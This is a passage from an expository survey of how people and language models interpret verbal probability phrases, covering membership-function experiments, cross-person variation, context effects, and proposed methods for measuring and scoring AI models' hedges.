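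A set of such answers yields a curve only if the differences in fit add up as differences in a quantity would. Measurement theorists call the conditions for this axioms. One standard axiom covers cases like the following. Suppose 0.60 fits the word better than 0.50 by at least as much as 0.80 fits better than 0.75, and 0.70 fits better than 0.60 by at least as much as 0.85 fits better than 0.80. Then 0.70 must fit better than 0.50 by at least as much as 0.85 fits better than 0.75. If a person's answers often broke this rule, no set of degrees could reproduce them, and the experimenters would have to conclude that the word had no such curve for that person. In both experiments, Wallsten and colleagues found that people's answers satisfied the axioms well.

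Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, repeated the procedure with 20 graduate students and set out the arithmetic. For each of five phrases, each student saw every pair from a set of six spinners and moved an arrow from the middle of a line toward the spinner that better exemplified the phrase. Suppose that a student judges "likely" with only three spinners, at 0.50, 0.68 and 0.86, and that moving the arrow all the way to one end counts as a lead of 1. She puts the 0.68 spinner ahead of the 0.50 spinner by 0.5, the 0.86 spinner ahead of the 0.50 spinner by 0.8, and the 0.86 spinner ahead of the 0.68 spinner by 0.4.

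1. Each spinner's score is its average lead, with a zero for the comparison with itself. The spinner at 0.50 scores (0 − 0.5 − 0.8)/3 = −0.43, the one at 0.68 scores (0.5 + 0 − 0.4)/3 = 0.03, and the one at 0.86 scores (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.40.
2. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 gives degrees of 0, 0.56 and 1.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since leads of 0.5 and 0.4 should add up to 0.9, not 0.8. Averaging spreads this error over the three scores.

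A weakness of this method is that it has no empirical ground for a true zero, as Rapoport and colleagues acknowledge. The comparisons show that 0.68 stands a little over halfway between the other two probabilities as an example of "likely", but they don't show whether 0.50 fits the word a little or not at all. If 0.50 fits to degree 0.4 instead of 0, then 0.68 fits to degree 0.74, and an alpha-cut at 0.6 that used to exclude 0.68 now includes it. The comparisons therefore measure the shape of the curve, but the ends of an alpha-cut depend partly on a convention about where to put zero.

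Wallsten and colleagues also tested whether the curves from the first task could predict the same people's answers in a second task. They showed them one spinner and two phrases, and asked which phrase described the spinner better and by how much. The curves predicted these answers satisfactorily.

In their review *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, Budescu and Wallsten (1995) concede that this could be called a weak test because the two tasks are so alike, but they also report harder ones. In one, people had to pick as fast as they could which of two expressions, in words or in numbers, meant the higher probability. People took longer when the two meanings were closer, and a standard model of such choices performed 70% better once the experimenters added membership functions.

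In another experiment, people bid for lotteries after a forecaster had described the chances in words. In 23% of cases, the forecaster's own estimate was a perfect example of the word according to the bidder's curve. In another 27%, it was not a perfect example, but the word still fitted better than any other the forecaster used for that probability. Budescu and Wallsten consider this remarkable, given how many different phrases the forecasters used. In the other half of cases, another of the forecaster's phrases for that probability would have suited the bidder at least as well.

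### Peaks and slopes

Rapoport and colleagues drew two curves for each student and phrase, one from comparisons and one from direct ratings, and sorted them by shape:

| Phrases | Rising | Falling | Single peak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely", "probable" | 17 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| "unlikely", "improbable" | 0 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| "very likely", "very probable" | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "very unlikely", "very improbable" | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
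| "possible" | 6 | 3 | 22 | 9 |

The doctor's trapezoid, which rises and then falls, resembles only about half the curves for "likely" and "probable". Most of the others were still rising at 0.95, the highest probability on the spinners. People with rising curves take "likely" to mean something close to "at least fairly probable", so for them 0.95 is the best example on the spinners, whereas the doctor would not use the word at 0.95 at all. A model that writes "likely" about claims that turn out true 95% of the time would therefore score badly against a peaked curve and very well against a rising one.

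For "very likely" and "very probable", 17 of the 20 curves were still rising at 0.95. Budescu and Wallsten note that a curve can look like a slope only because the spinners stopped short of the end of the scale, so some of these curves may turn down before 1. Still, most people's best example of "very likely" seems to be 0.95 or higher, while its value in Duan and colleagues' lookup table is 0.853.

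These two figures need not conflict. Suppose someone's curve for "very likely" rises in a straight line from degree 0 at a probability of 0.50 to degree 1 at a probability of 1.00. The peak is at 1.00, but the average probability, weighted by how well each one fits the phrase, is 0.83. Budescu and Wallsten describe both ways of reducing a curve to a point and leave open which is better. A tester who uses a point estimate has to choose one, and for a sloping curve the choice can shift the estimate by more than 0.1.

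People disagreed most about "possible". Over half of its curves had a single peak, but six rose and three fell across the range the students saw, from 0.32 to 0.77. A student with a rising curve treats 0.77 as a better example of "possible" than 0.50, perhaps because a more probable event is more clearly possible. A student with a falling curve seems to take the word as a hint that the event probably won't happen. Nine curves had no shape that made sense for the word, and the answers about "possible" also fitted the scaling model worst. Averaging a rising curve and a falling one can produce a nearly flat curve that describes neither student. Rapoport and colleagues therefore call averaging across people meaningless, and their objection applies equally to a table that gives "possible" a single value.

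### "Very" and "rather"

Rapoport and colleagues used the same data to test the rules that fuzzy set theorists had proposed for compound phrases. Zadeh's rule for "very" multiplies each degree of membership by itself. Hersh and Caramazza's experiment with squares had favored sliding the whole curve along the scale, but Rapoport and colleagues found nearly the opposite. For each of the ten students whose curve for the plain word only rose or only fell, they subtracted the curve for the "very" phrase from the curve for the plain word. The shape of the difference fitted a rule of Zadeh's kind for seven of the students and the sliding rule for none.

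This test could reject the sliding rule even if the rule were correct. Rapoport and colleagues took the rule to imply that the difference between the two curves would be the same at every probability, which is true only if the curves are straight lines. They had also rescaled every curve to a maximum of 1. Two rising curves that both reach 1 at 0.95 differ by zero there, so the difference could not be both constant and above zero.

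Squaring fails for the other ten students, who had a single peak for the plain word. It narrows a peak without moving it, but for seven of these ten, adding "very" turned the peak into a slope that ran to the end of the range. Sliding can produce this slope by pushing the peak past the last spinner. Rapoport and colleagues concluded that no available model covered all their findings on "very".

Neither proposed model of "rather" matched the data. In one, the word widens the curve, the reverse of squaring. In the other, from Lakoff, it first squares the degrees and then sharpens the contrast between high and low ones. The word's effect also had no consistent direction across students, so "rather likely" may be weaker than "likely" for some and stronger for others. Rapoport and colleagues advise designers of practical systems to avoid "rather".

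### Cheaper methods

Comparing spinners in pairs is laborious, because six spinners make 15 pairs for each phrase and 11 make 55. Rating each spinner directly needs only six or 11 judgments. Rapoport and colleagues had their students do this too, by moving an arrow along a line from a poor description to a good one. The two methods nearly always gave curves of the same shape and were equally stable from one session to the next. But the curve from direct ratings was higher in 52 of the 100 pairs of curves and lower in only 11, which made the words look vaguer.

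To decide between the methods, the experimenters also had the students rank the six spinners from best to worst example, without judging how much better one was than another. The order from the comparisons agreed with these rankings slightly more closely than the order from the direct ratings did, with average correlations of 0.88 and 0.82. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that rating against an internal scale adds error, though they accept that the meaning might change with the question. They still think direct ratings are often good enough. The choice matters to a tester because an alpha-cut from direct ratings will usually be wider than one from comparisons, even for the same person and word.

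Some researchers ask each person for only three numbers: the lowest, best and highest probability that a phrase could stand for. They then draw a triangle, with degree 0 at the two limits and degree 1 at the best value. If someone answers 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90 for "likely", a probability of 0.65 lies halfway up the left side and gets degree 0.5. The straight sides are the researchers' assumption. The doctor, for whom everything from 0.65 to 0.80 fits "likely" perfectly, would have to pick one best value, and the rest of that range would get degrees below 1. The triangle does record the lowest and highest probabilities that a person accepts for a phrase, and answers from many people show how much those limits vary.

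Other studies collect the same three numbers from each person (a best value and lower and upper limits) but fit one smooth curve to the whole group. The average best value sets the curve's center, the average limits set its width, and the spread of the answers determines how steep its sides are. This is useful for a designer who needs one definition of "probable" for everybody. But the curve mixes two kinds of vagueness, because its sides become less steep both when people disagree and when the word's meaning is vague to each person.

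Surveys that ask about acceptable or best values across a group run the same risk. Budescu and Wallsten describe a 1989 study in which Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz gave 115 people 18 phrases and 19 probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95. The participants chose a single number for each phrase, all the numbers acceptable for each phrase, and all the phrases acceptable for each number. The three tasks gave similar distributions of answers, with average correlations above 0.85. When plotted, the distributions look much like membership functions.

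But, as with Bonissone and Decker's trapezoids, disagreement between people can produce such a curve even if the word has sharp boundaries for each person. Conversely, if all 100 people had the doctor's trapezoid and gave its midpoint when asked for one number, the survey would show no spread, even though the word was vague to each of them. Budescu and Wallsten add that the spread could simply come from errors in the answers.

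Asking people for one number per expression works well for finding a group's typical answer. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals put percentages on 12 expressions that described how probable a symptom was, and the three groups' medians were almost the same. Such agreement encouraged hopes of a common vocabulary, and Budescu and Wallsten credit Mosteller and Youtz (1990) with the best case for one. But similar medians are weak evidence that two particular people understand each other, since the members of each group could still disagree widely among themselves.

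People don't treat numerical probabilities as completely exact either. Shapiro and Wallsten had people place verbal and numerical probabilities on an unnumbered scale, marking a best, a highest and a lowest position for each. The span from lowest to highest was narrower for numbers than for words, but it was not zero. A tester who replaces "likely" with "70%" therefore removes much, though perhaps not all, of the vagueness a reader would perceive.

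### Large differences between people, small ones within them

Wallsten and colleagues found that the curves differed greatly from person to person, but each person's curves stayed much the same. In the later experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, the average correlation between a student's curves in two sessions was 0.86. The sessions were usually only a day or two apart, so the correlation is evidence that the curves aren't random, but not that they stay the same for years.

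People differ in the range of probabilities they think a word covers and in the shape of its membership curve, as well as in its central value. Budescu and Wallsten report an experiment in which 44% of the curves for "very good chance" had a single peak and another 44% kept rising as the probability increased. People also differ in which words they use. Twenty people who described 11 spinners in their own words produced 111 phrases. In a 1993 calibration experiment, 21 people each chose eight phrases from a list of 64, in addition to three that everyone had to use. Together they chose 60 different phrases, 20 of which only one person chose.

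How consistently a person uses a probability word depends on the task. People who translate a word into a number on two occasions give similar answers, but when they choose words to describe spinners, they apply the same word to a considerable range of probabilities. In about half the cases in one experiment, this variation was larger than the variation between people. Membership functions can explain both results. Someone asked for a number may give the peak of the curve each time, while someone choosing a word will accept any that fits well enough. People can therefore give nearly the same number each time for a word they use quite loosely.

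### The effect of context

Each of these curves describes a word in a particular setting. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains meant a higher probability in December than in October. Across nine terms, the probability a word conveyed averaged over 0.11 higher when the event had a high base rate (was common in general) than when it had a low one. The effect was strongest for words such as "likely" and "possible" and weaker for words such as "improbable".

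They also tested weather forecasters, whose official lexicon allowed "chance" only for rain probabilities of 0.3 to 0.5. In medical contexts, the forecasters took the word to mean a probability of 0.39 on average when it described whether a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken, but 0.18 when it described a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. This suggests that a lexicon learned for one subject doesn't carry over to others. Budescu and Wallsten conclude more broadly that nobody can legislate meanings, but the forecasters may still have followed the lexicon when they talked about rain.

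It is also unclear whether base rates change what the word means to readers or only what they conclude from it. A reader who applies Bayes' rule combines the curve with a prior, so "chance" should lead to a lower estimate for a rare event even if the curve stays the same. Ruth Beyth-Marom, whose 1982 data Bonissone and Decker used for their trapezoids, found that political forecasters disagreed more about words in real reports than about the same words in isolation. She raised the possibility that they were judging the events as well as the words.

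In an experiment, Tsao and Wallsten measured the curve directly and found that it can move with the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the curve for "even chance" tended to peak at 0.50, and with four it tended to peak at 0.25. Curves for words such as "likely" also shifted toward lower probabilities when there were four outcomes. A doctor choosing among four diagnoses may therefore fairly say "likely pneumonia" at a probability that would be too low for "likely" if the only question were whether the patient had pneumonia.

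The other words available seem to affect which word people choose more than they affect each word's curve. Fillenbaum and colleagues measured curves for five core words, including "likely" and "possible", both alone and in longer lists that added phrases such as "very likely" and "almost certain". The additions did not change the location, spread or shape of the core curves, but people judged the core words most appropriate less often. These people, at least, judged how well a word fits separately from whether it is the best word to use, which helps with the earlier question of whether the upper slope of "likely" marks where the word stops being true or where a speaker prefers a stronger one.

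In the same experiment, people's curves were broader and closer to 0.5 for phrases that others had selected than for phrases they had selected themselves. A test that uses people's curves for their own phrases may therefore underestimate how vague a chatbot's "likely" is to the reader.

### Translating between vocabularies

One response to this variety is to make everyone use the same words or to print numbers beside them. In 2004, Tzur Karelitz and Budescu explored letting people keep their own words and translating between them. If a forecaster's and a reader's curves are both recorded, a program can replace each of the forecaster's phrases with the reader's phrase whose curve is most similar.

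A simpler translator would need only the order of the phrases. If "good chance" is the forecaster's third-highest phrase and "likely" is the reader's, the translator replaces "good chance" with "likely". When 29 students at the University of Maryland each chose seven phrases to cover the scale from 0 to 100%, they used 102 different phrases. "Almost certain" appeared anywhere from third to sixth place from the bottom. Yet even different phrases had similar meanings when they held the same place on two students' lists.

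The setup made this result more likely, because the experimenters encouraged the students to begin with phrases for 0%, 50% and 100% and then fill the gaps. Two lists that share three fixed points tend to line up. People don't normally choose seven phrases at even intervals, and someone with five words for high probabilities and two for low ones would be harder to translate by rank. Translation also requires a record of each person's vocabulary, and it corrects only for disagreement between people, so a vague phrase is still vague after translation.

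### Which way a phrase points

A more basic objection is that curves over probabilities omit part of what a hedge conveys. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun argue that most probability phrases are either positive or negative, whatever number they suggest. A positive phrase directs attention to reasons why the event might happen, and a negative one to reasons why it might not. A doctor who puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.3 could write "there is a chance of pneumonia", which leads the reader to think about the fever, or "pneumonia is doubtful", which leads the reader to think about the clear X-ray.

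Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, found that a phrase's membership function predicts its direction. This weakens the objection that membership functions fail to capture direction, since a researcher who has measured the function already has some information about direction.

But a curve can predict a phrase's direction without representing it. Positive phrases such as "likely" mostly stand for high probabilities and negative ones such as "doubtful" for low ones, so someone who knew only where a curve was centered could guess the direction of many phrases. Pairs such as "a chance" and "doubtful" are harder because their curves may overlap heavily even though one phrase is positive and the other negative. A test that compares only curves could give a model the same score for either phrase, even if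 they would leave a patient with different impressions.

Moxey and Sanford go further and argue that membership functions are the wrong tool for representing meaning, partly because meanings change with context. Budescu and Wallsten call this view very pessimistic. They suggest that each person may have a basic curve for each phrase, which the context, the speaker's intention and the direction of the conversation modify. The theory would be useful only if a given context changed every phrase's curve in a similar way, which nobody had tested when they wrote their review.

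## Experiments that ask language models what probability words mean

Most experiments on language models have asked which number a word stands for, a simpler question than the one in the spinner experiments. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models this question about 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from Mistral-7B, which can run on a personal computer, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

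### One number for each word

In the first prompt, the researchers asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. In the second prompt, they also asked for a reason in three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times per word. The researchers compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's norms, which pool 20 older studies of people.

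On the first prompt, the models' average ratings put the words in the same order as people's. The models' values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were very close to people's, with hardly any variation. The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

That gap may be partly an effect of averaging. In the human studies, answers for "possible" split into a group near 0 and a group near 50. If everyone had answered exactly 0 or 50, a mean of 37 would imply that about three-quarters answered 50. A model that answered 50 would then agree with most people but miss their average by 13 points. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word, so 51 may not describe them well either.

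Petridis and colleagues also checked whether opposite words are mirror images, in which case their averages would add up to 100:

| Pair | Models' total | People's total |
|---|---|---|
| "impossible" and "certain" | 99.9 | 98 |
| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 95.7 | 93 |
| "improbable" and "probable" | 91.3 | 84 |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 95.7 | 85 |

Someone who takes "likely" to mean 70% would presumably take "likely not pneumonia" to mean a 30% chance of pneumonia. On that assumption, people's total of 85 means that they read "unlikely pneumonia" as a chance 15 percentage points lower than "likely not pneumonia". For the models, the difference is only about 4 points. A model rewriting a medical note could therefore replace one phrase with the other as nearly equivalent and change what the reader understands.

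Based on the totals, the upward shift was about 11 points for "likely" and "unlikely" together, or 5 to 6 points per word. Across the whole list, the shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but with only 19 models this difference could be due to chance.

Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability a model assigns to side effects when it writes that they are "unlikely". This follows only if the model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities it gives when asked to define the word, and neither prompt tested whether it does.

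Asking for a reason made most models' answers more consistent from run to run, most clearly for "very unlikely", but it did not remove the upward shift, and it moved the models' answers further apart. Some of the reasons showed that a model had failed to follow the task. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, after explaining that the prompt's text was an unusual string of words. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, citing a lack of context, and once put it at 90%. Without the reasons, a tester might have mistaken these scattered answers for evidence that the words were vague.

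Several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much less consistent answers for "possible" when they had to explain themselves. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brings out the two interpretations of the word that divide people. Ten answers per model were too few to check whether the answers formed two separate peaks.

### From a number to a word and back

A third test compared each model's reading of words with its choice of words:

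1. The researchers drew a number from 0 to 100 at random, such as 43, and asked the model for a word or short phrase that described this probability.
2. In a separate query, they asked the model what probability the phrase represented.
3. They recorded the distance between the two numbers. If the model wrote "about even" and then 50, the error was 7.

Each model made 150 of these round trips, five for each of 30 draws.

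A model that always returned 50, whatever the starting number, would be off by 25 on average, so a useful model has to do better than that. Its average error usually can't reach zero, though, because it returns only a limited set of values. With four evenly spaced values (12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5), the starting number is at most 12.5 from the nearest one and 6.25 away on average. In general, the lowest possible average error with k values is 25/k. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing did as well as the real one.

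| Model | Values it came back with | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family. The 26B version of Gemma4, for example, had an error of 7.61. Four models had errors above 25: Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano. For Mistral-7B, about 10% of the random pairings did at least as well as the real one, so its answers may have had nothing to do with the starting number. Random pairings almost never did as well for Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano, so their answers did depend on the starting number, but always answering 50 would have been more accurate.

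Petridis and colleagues attribute the error above the lowest possible value mainly to inconsistency, though they grant that badly spaced values, which could have a large effect, also add to it. If three of a model's nine values each covered a quarter of the scale and the other six shared the last quarter, its average error would be 4.9, nearly the same as GPT-5.4's, even if it used every word with perfect consistency. The round trip therefore can't distinguish a model that uses a few words very broadly from one that uses words inconsistently.

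### The same words in sentences

The prompts in these tests gave the models a probability word without tying it to a real event. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked the models to estimate the event's probability. Kejriwal wrote about the study in Fortune (2026) after it was published in *npj Complexity*, but the models it tested, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

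The human answers came from the survey of 123 people that Tian and colleagues had used for their lookup table. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". The two medians matched for "about even", "highly likely" and "almost certain". Models and people agreed most closely in the middle and near the top of the scale, as in the later results of Petridis and colleagues.

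Changing the subject of a sentence from "he" to "she" made no significant difference, but changing the language sometimes did. When the prompt was in Chinese, the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. Translation may explain this, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

These comparisons with people mix two kinds of spread. The human answers vary because 123 people understood the phrases differently. The models always gave their most probable answer, so their 15 answers per phrase vary only because each phrase appeared in 15 sentences. With a set of sentences about someone's habits, such as ordering the same dish at a restaurant, the GPT models gave the same number every time for each of several phrases, including "highly likely". This shows that changing the sentence didn't affect the answer, not that the phrases had become less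 vague.

Tang and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 chooses words. In one question, it was given the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of which were below 99, and had to choose "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" to describe how likely another specimen from the same population was to be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency. On one of them it was nearly perfect, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase even as the probability rose.

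### When a model knows the answer

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested 14 expressions of uncertainty on 94 people and ten models. They asked what probability a speaker gives a statement. For example, if Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, what probability does Maria give it? Nobody can look up the pets, so the answer should depend only on the word "likely". Asking how probable the event itself is would encourage a model to use what it already knows about such events.

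Seven of the ten models matched the group's answers better than the average person did. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen person had given the same number, which favors a model that always gives the most popular answer. Suppose 40% of people take "likely" to mean 70, 30% take it to mean 75 and 30% take it to mean 80. A model that always answers 70 scores 0.40, while a model that reproduces the human mix scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34. A high score is good evidence that a model's answers match the typical meaning of a word, but not that they vary as much as people's do. Belem and colleagues found that the models' answers were much more concentrated than people's.

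They then repeated the test with statements that are plainly true or false, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru. The models still had to judge how sure the speaker was, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. But the six best models answered 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. On 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by 6 to 17 points.

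A similar effect appeared when ChatGPT wrote headlines in June 2024 for two passages, each reporting that scientists judged a claim "probable". ChatGPT wrote a confident headline when the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, but a tentative one when it was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. A cautious headline about a false medical claim may be desirable, but it misrepresents how sure the scientists in the passage were.

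This bias could distort honesty tests that use a language model as the judge, as Yona and colleagues do to measure how decisive an answer sounds. A judge that can identify the true claims may give "possibly" a higher number in those claims than in false ones. The hedges would then appear to separate true claims from false ones better than they do for a reader who doesn't know the answers. The models that Belem and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased. Petridis and colleagues could not have detected this bias, because their prompts contained no statements that a model could identify as true or false.

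### Looking for fuzzy curves

An older experiment looked for whole curves, though for temperature words rather than probability words. In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) used a version of RoBERTa, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and recorded the probability it assigned to "It is warm in the living room" following from the first sentence. They did this for "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" at every degree over a wide range.

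Misra and Rayz also tested Zadeh's rule for "very", which squares each degree of membership. If "hot" means roughly "very warm", its curve should resemble the squared curve for "warm". They tried 100 powers from 1 to 8, and a power close to 2 fitted best, whether the temperatures were in Fahrenheit, in Celsius or without a unit. Individual scores fitted less closely. At 70 degrees in the living room, "warm" scored 0.90, so squaring predicts 0.81 for "hot", but "hot" scored 0.71. The pattern did not hold for the cold words.

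Misra and Rayz caution that their scores are probabilities and not degrees of membership. The scores might still count as both, since Lawry and colleagues define a degree of membership as the probability that a word is appropriate. A more serious problem is that a middling score can come from gaps in what the model learned as well as from a borderline case. At 50°C, for example, RoBERTa favored "cold" over "hot". The experiment found smooth curves, but they are poor evidence about what the words mean.

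### Why repeated answers don't make a curve

The newer experiments collect one number per prompt, so they don't measure membership functions either. That number shows which probability the model picks for "likely", but not how well the word fits other probabilities. A model with the doctor's trapezoidal membership function for "likely" might answer 72 every time, and the word would then seem to mean exactly 72%.

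The spread of a model's answers over many runs of the same prompt is a poor measure of how vague a word is, because it can change while the word's meaning stays the same. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible outputs. Suppose a model is asked what percentage "likely" means, and its probabilities for the answers 70, 75 and 80 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it gives the answers in those proportions, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. At 0.5, it gives them in proportion to the squares of those probabilities, and the standard deviation drops to 2.4. At 0, it always answers 70.

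Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 how much of their time architects should spend on innovation if they were to spend "slightly more" on it, then repeated the question with nine other words, such as "drastically". At a temperature of 0, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced an answer of 50% in every one of 30 runs, so the answers had no spread even though the words are vague. At a temperature of 0.7, the answers varied but still did not distinguish between the words.

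Petridis and colleagues left each model at its provider's default temperature because most users get that setting. This is a sensible way to find out what users will see, but the defaults differ, so a larger spread in one model's answers may only reflect a higher temperature.

### How to measure a model's membership functions

To measure a curve, an experimenter has to fix the probability and ask about the word. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, 60 of which are red, and someone draws one without looking. The probability of red is 60%, and the model has no other knowledge that could affect its answer. The experiment would have three parts:

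1. The model rates from 0 to 100 how well "It is likely that the ball is red" describes the situation. It does this for every word and for every 5% step from 0% to 100%. With 11 words, that makes 231 ratings.
2. For the same bags, the model fills in the missing word in "It is ___ that the ball is red". The experimenter repeats this many times and records how often the model writes each word at each step.
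3. The experimenter compares the two curves for each word.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz used similar steps when they surveyed people for *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, but they asked only which phrases were acceptable at each step, not how well each phrase fitted.

The two curves could differ a lot. These numbers for "likely" are invented:

| Red balls out of 100 | How well "likely" fits | How often the model writes "likely" |
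|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 75 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 90 | 0.80 | 10% |

With 90 red balls, "likely" still fits well, but the model usually prefers "very likely". Similarly, people in the experiment by Fillenbaum and colleagues chose the core words less often when they were given longer lists.

Testers need the second curve to infer, using Bayes' rule, the probability behind a model's "likely", but they need a curve of the first kind, preferably one collected from the people who will read the answer, to decide whether "likely" was a fair description of a 90% chance.

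No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both curves for probability words. The closest is *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), which studies words for quantity. In it, 203 people rated how accurately sentences such as "There are many apples in the image" described pictures of 2 to 100 objects. *VAQUUM* ran similar tests on five models that process both images and text. It measured how likely each model was to produce each sentence as a description of the picture, and also prompted the models for ratings from 0 to 100.

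The ratings were unrelated to the models' probabilities of writing the same sentences. For instance, two models rated "some" as accurate regardless of the number of objects, but their probability of writing "some" did not follow that pattern. The models were small, and words for quantity may behave differently from words for probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model writes "unlikely" at the probabilities it gives when asked what the word means.

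Other studies test only one direction, either from proportions to words or from words to percentages. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) recorded which of "a few", "some", "many" and "most" models chose for different proportions of objects. The model o4-mini ordered the four words as people do, while GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many". *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) collected percentages or percentage ranges from 25 people for words such as "some" and "most", to compare with models. A range shows which percentages are acceptable for a word, but not how well each one fits.

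Most of the ratings from Wong and colleagues' models were close to 0 or 100, and the bag experiment might run into the same problem. If a model rates "likely" at 0 for 55 red balls and 100 for 60, the word may have a sharp cutoff for that model, or the model may be bad at using a scale. Averaging over many runs would smooth the cutoff into a slope, but the slope would again depend on the temperature.

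It would help to ask the model whether "likely" describes 60 or 70 red balls better, and by how much, as Wallsten and colleagues did with spinners. The 21 steps make 210 pairs for each word, which would exhaust a person but would take little compute to run on a model. The experimenter could also test the answers against the same axioms to check whether the model has a membership function for the word.

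Even a good set of curves would describe only how a model uses words when the prompt gives an exact probability. Ordinary questions don't give one, so Duan and colleagues use a method called VOCAL, which fits a number to each hedge from how often the model's answers are correct.

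## Hedges scored against right and wrong answers

A tester who knows which answers are correct can check a model's hedges without knowing what probability the model assigned to each answer. If a model marks 100 answers "likely" and 58 of them are correct, the tester only has to decide whether 58% is a fair rate for "likely". That decision can depend on whether "likely" is represented by a single number, a distribution or a membership function.

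### Words against numbers

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Zimmer argued that people should judge uncertainty better in words than in numbers, because they had words for uncertainty long before probability theory appeared in the seventeenth century. Budescu and Wallsten describe his experiment, in which 90 soldiers answered 150 political science questions and stated their confidence in words. The soldiers seemed less overconfident than people usually are with numbers, but they had very few phrases to choose from, and Zimmer did not collect comparable numerical judgments.

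In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) had 21 people judge 600 statements about geography, demography and history, using words in some sessions and numbers in others. Half of the statements were true and half were their false counterparts, as in "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Oslo is south of Rome". Each person used "toss-up", two other fixed phrases and eight of their own choice, and supplied a membership function for every phrase. Scoring still required a single number for each phrase, but that number could come from the person's own membership function instead of a table of averages. This largely removes disagreement between people about what a phrase means from the test.

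People scored almost the same whether they answered in words or numbers. Either way, their probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to about 1. The experiment's three payoff conditions changed how people spread their answers over the scale and how overconfident they were, but not the difference between words and numbers.

People answered 0.5 more often than "toss-up". With those middle answers excluded, they were more overconfident in words than in numbers. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people with only a vague opinion choose 0.5, which they can defend whatever the truth turns out to be, whereas words let them express the opinion honestly. If so, tests with numbers underestimate people's overconfidence.

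Another possible explanation is random error. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) defines overconfidence as ratings that are too extreme on a scale from 0 to 1, so that claims rated 0.9 are true less than 90% of the time and claims rated 0.1 are true more than 10% of the time. Random error in the ratings contributes to this pattern. Suppose someone correctly believes that each statement has an even chance of being true, but reports 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 at random. Half of the statements given each rating are true, so the ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 look too extreme even though the belief behind them is accurate.

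Verbal judgments may contain more of this error than numerical ones. In an experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, people saw balls drawn from one of two urns and judged which urn they came from. Their verbal judgments varied more than their numerical ones. When the experimenters replaced each phrase with the peak of the person's curve, the verbal judgments were more accurate on average. When they used the curve's weighted average instead, people changed their opinions too little, and the shortfall was the same in words and in numbers.

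### Counting one answer in many bins

Wang and colleagues score each phrase using its whole distribution instead of a single point. They represent the phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump centered on 0.5.

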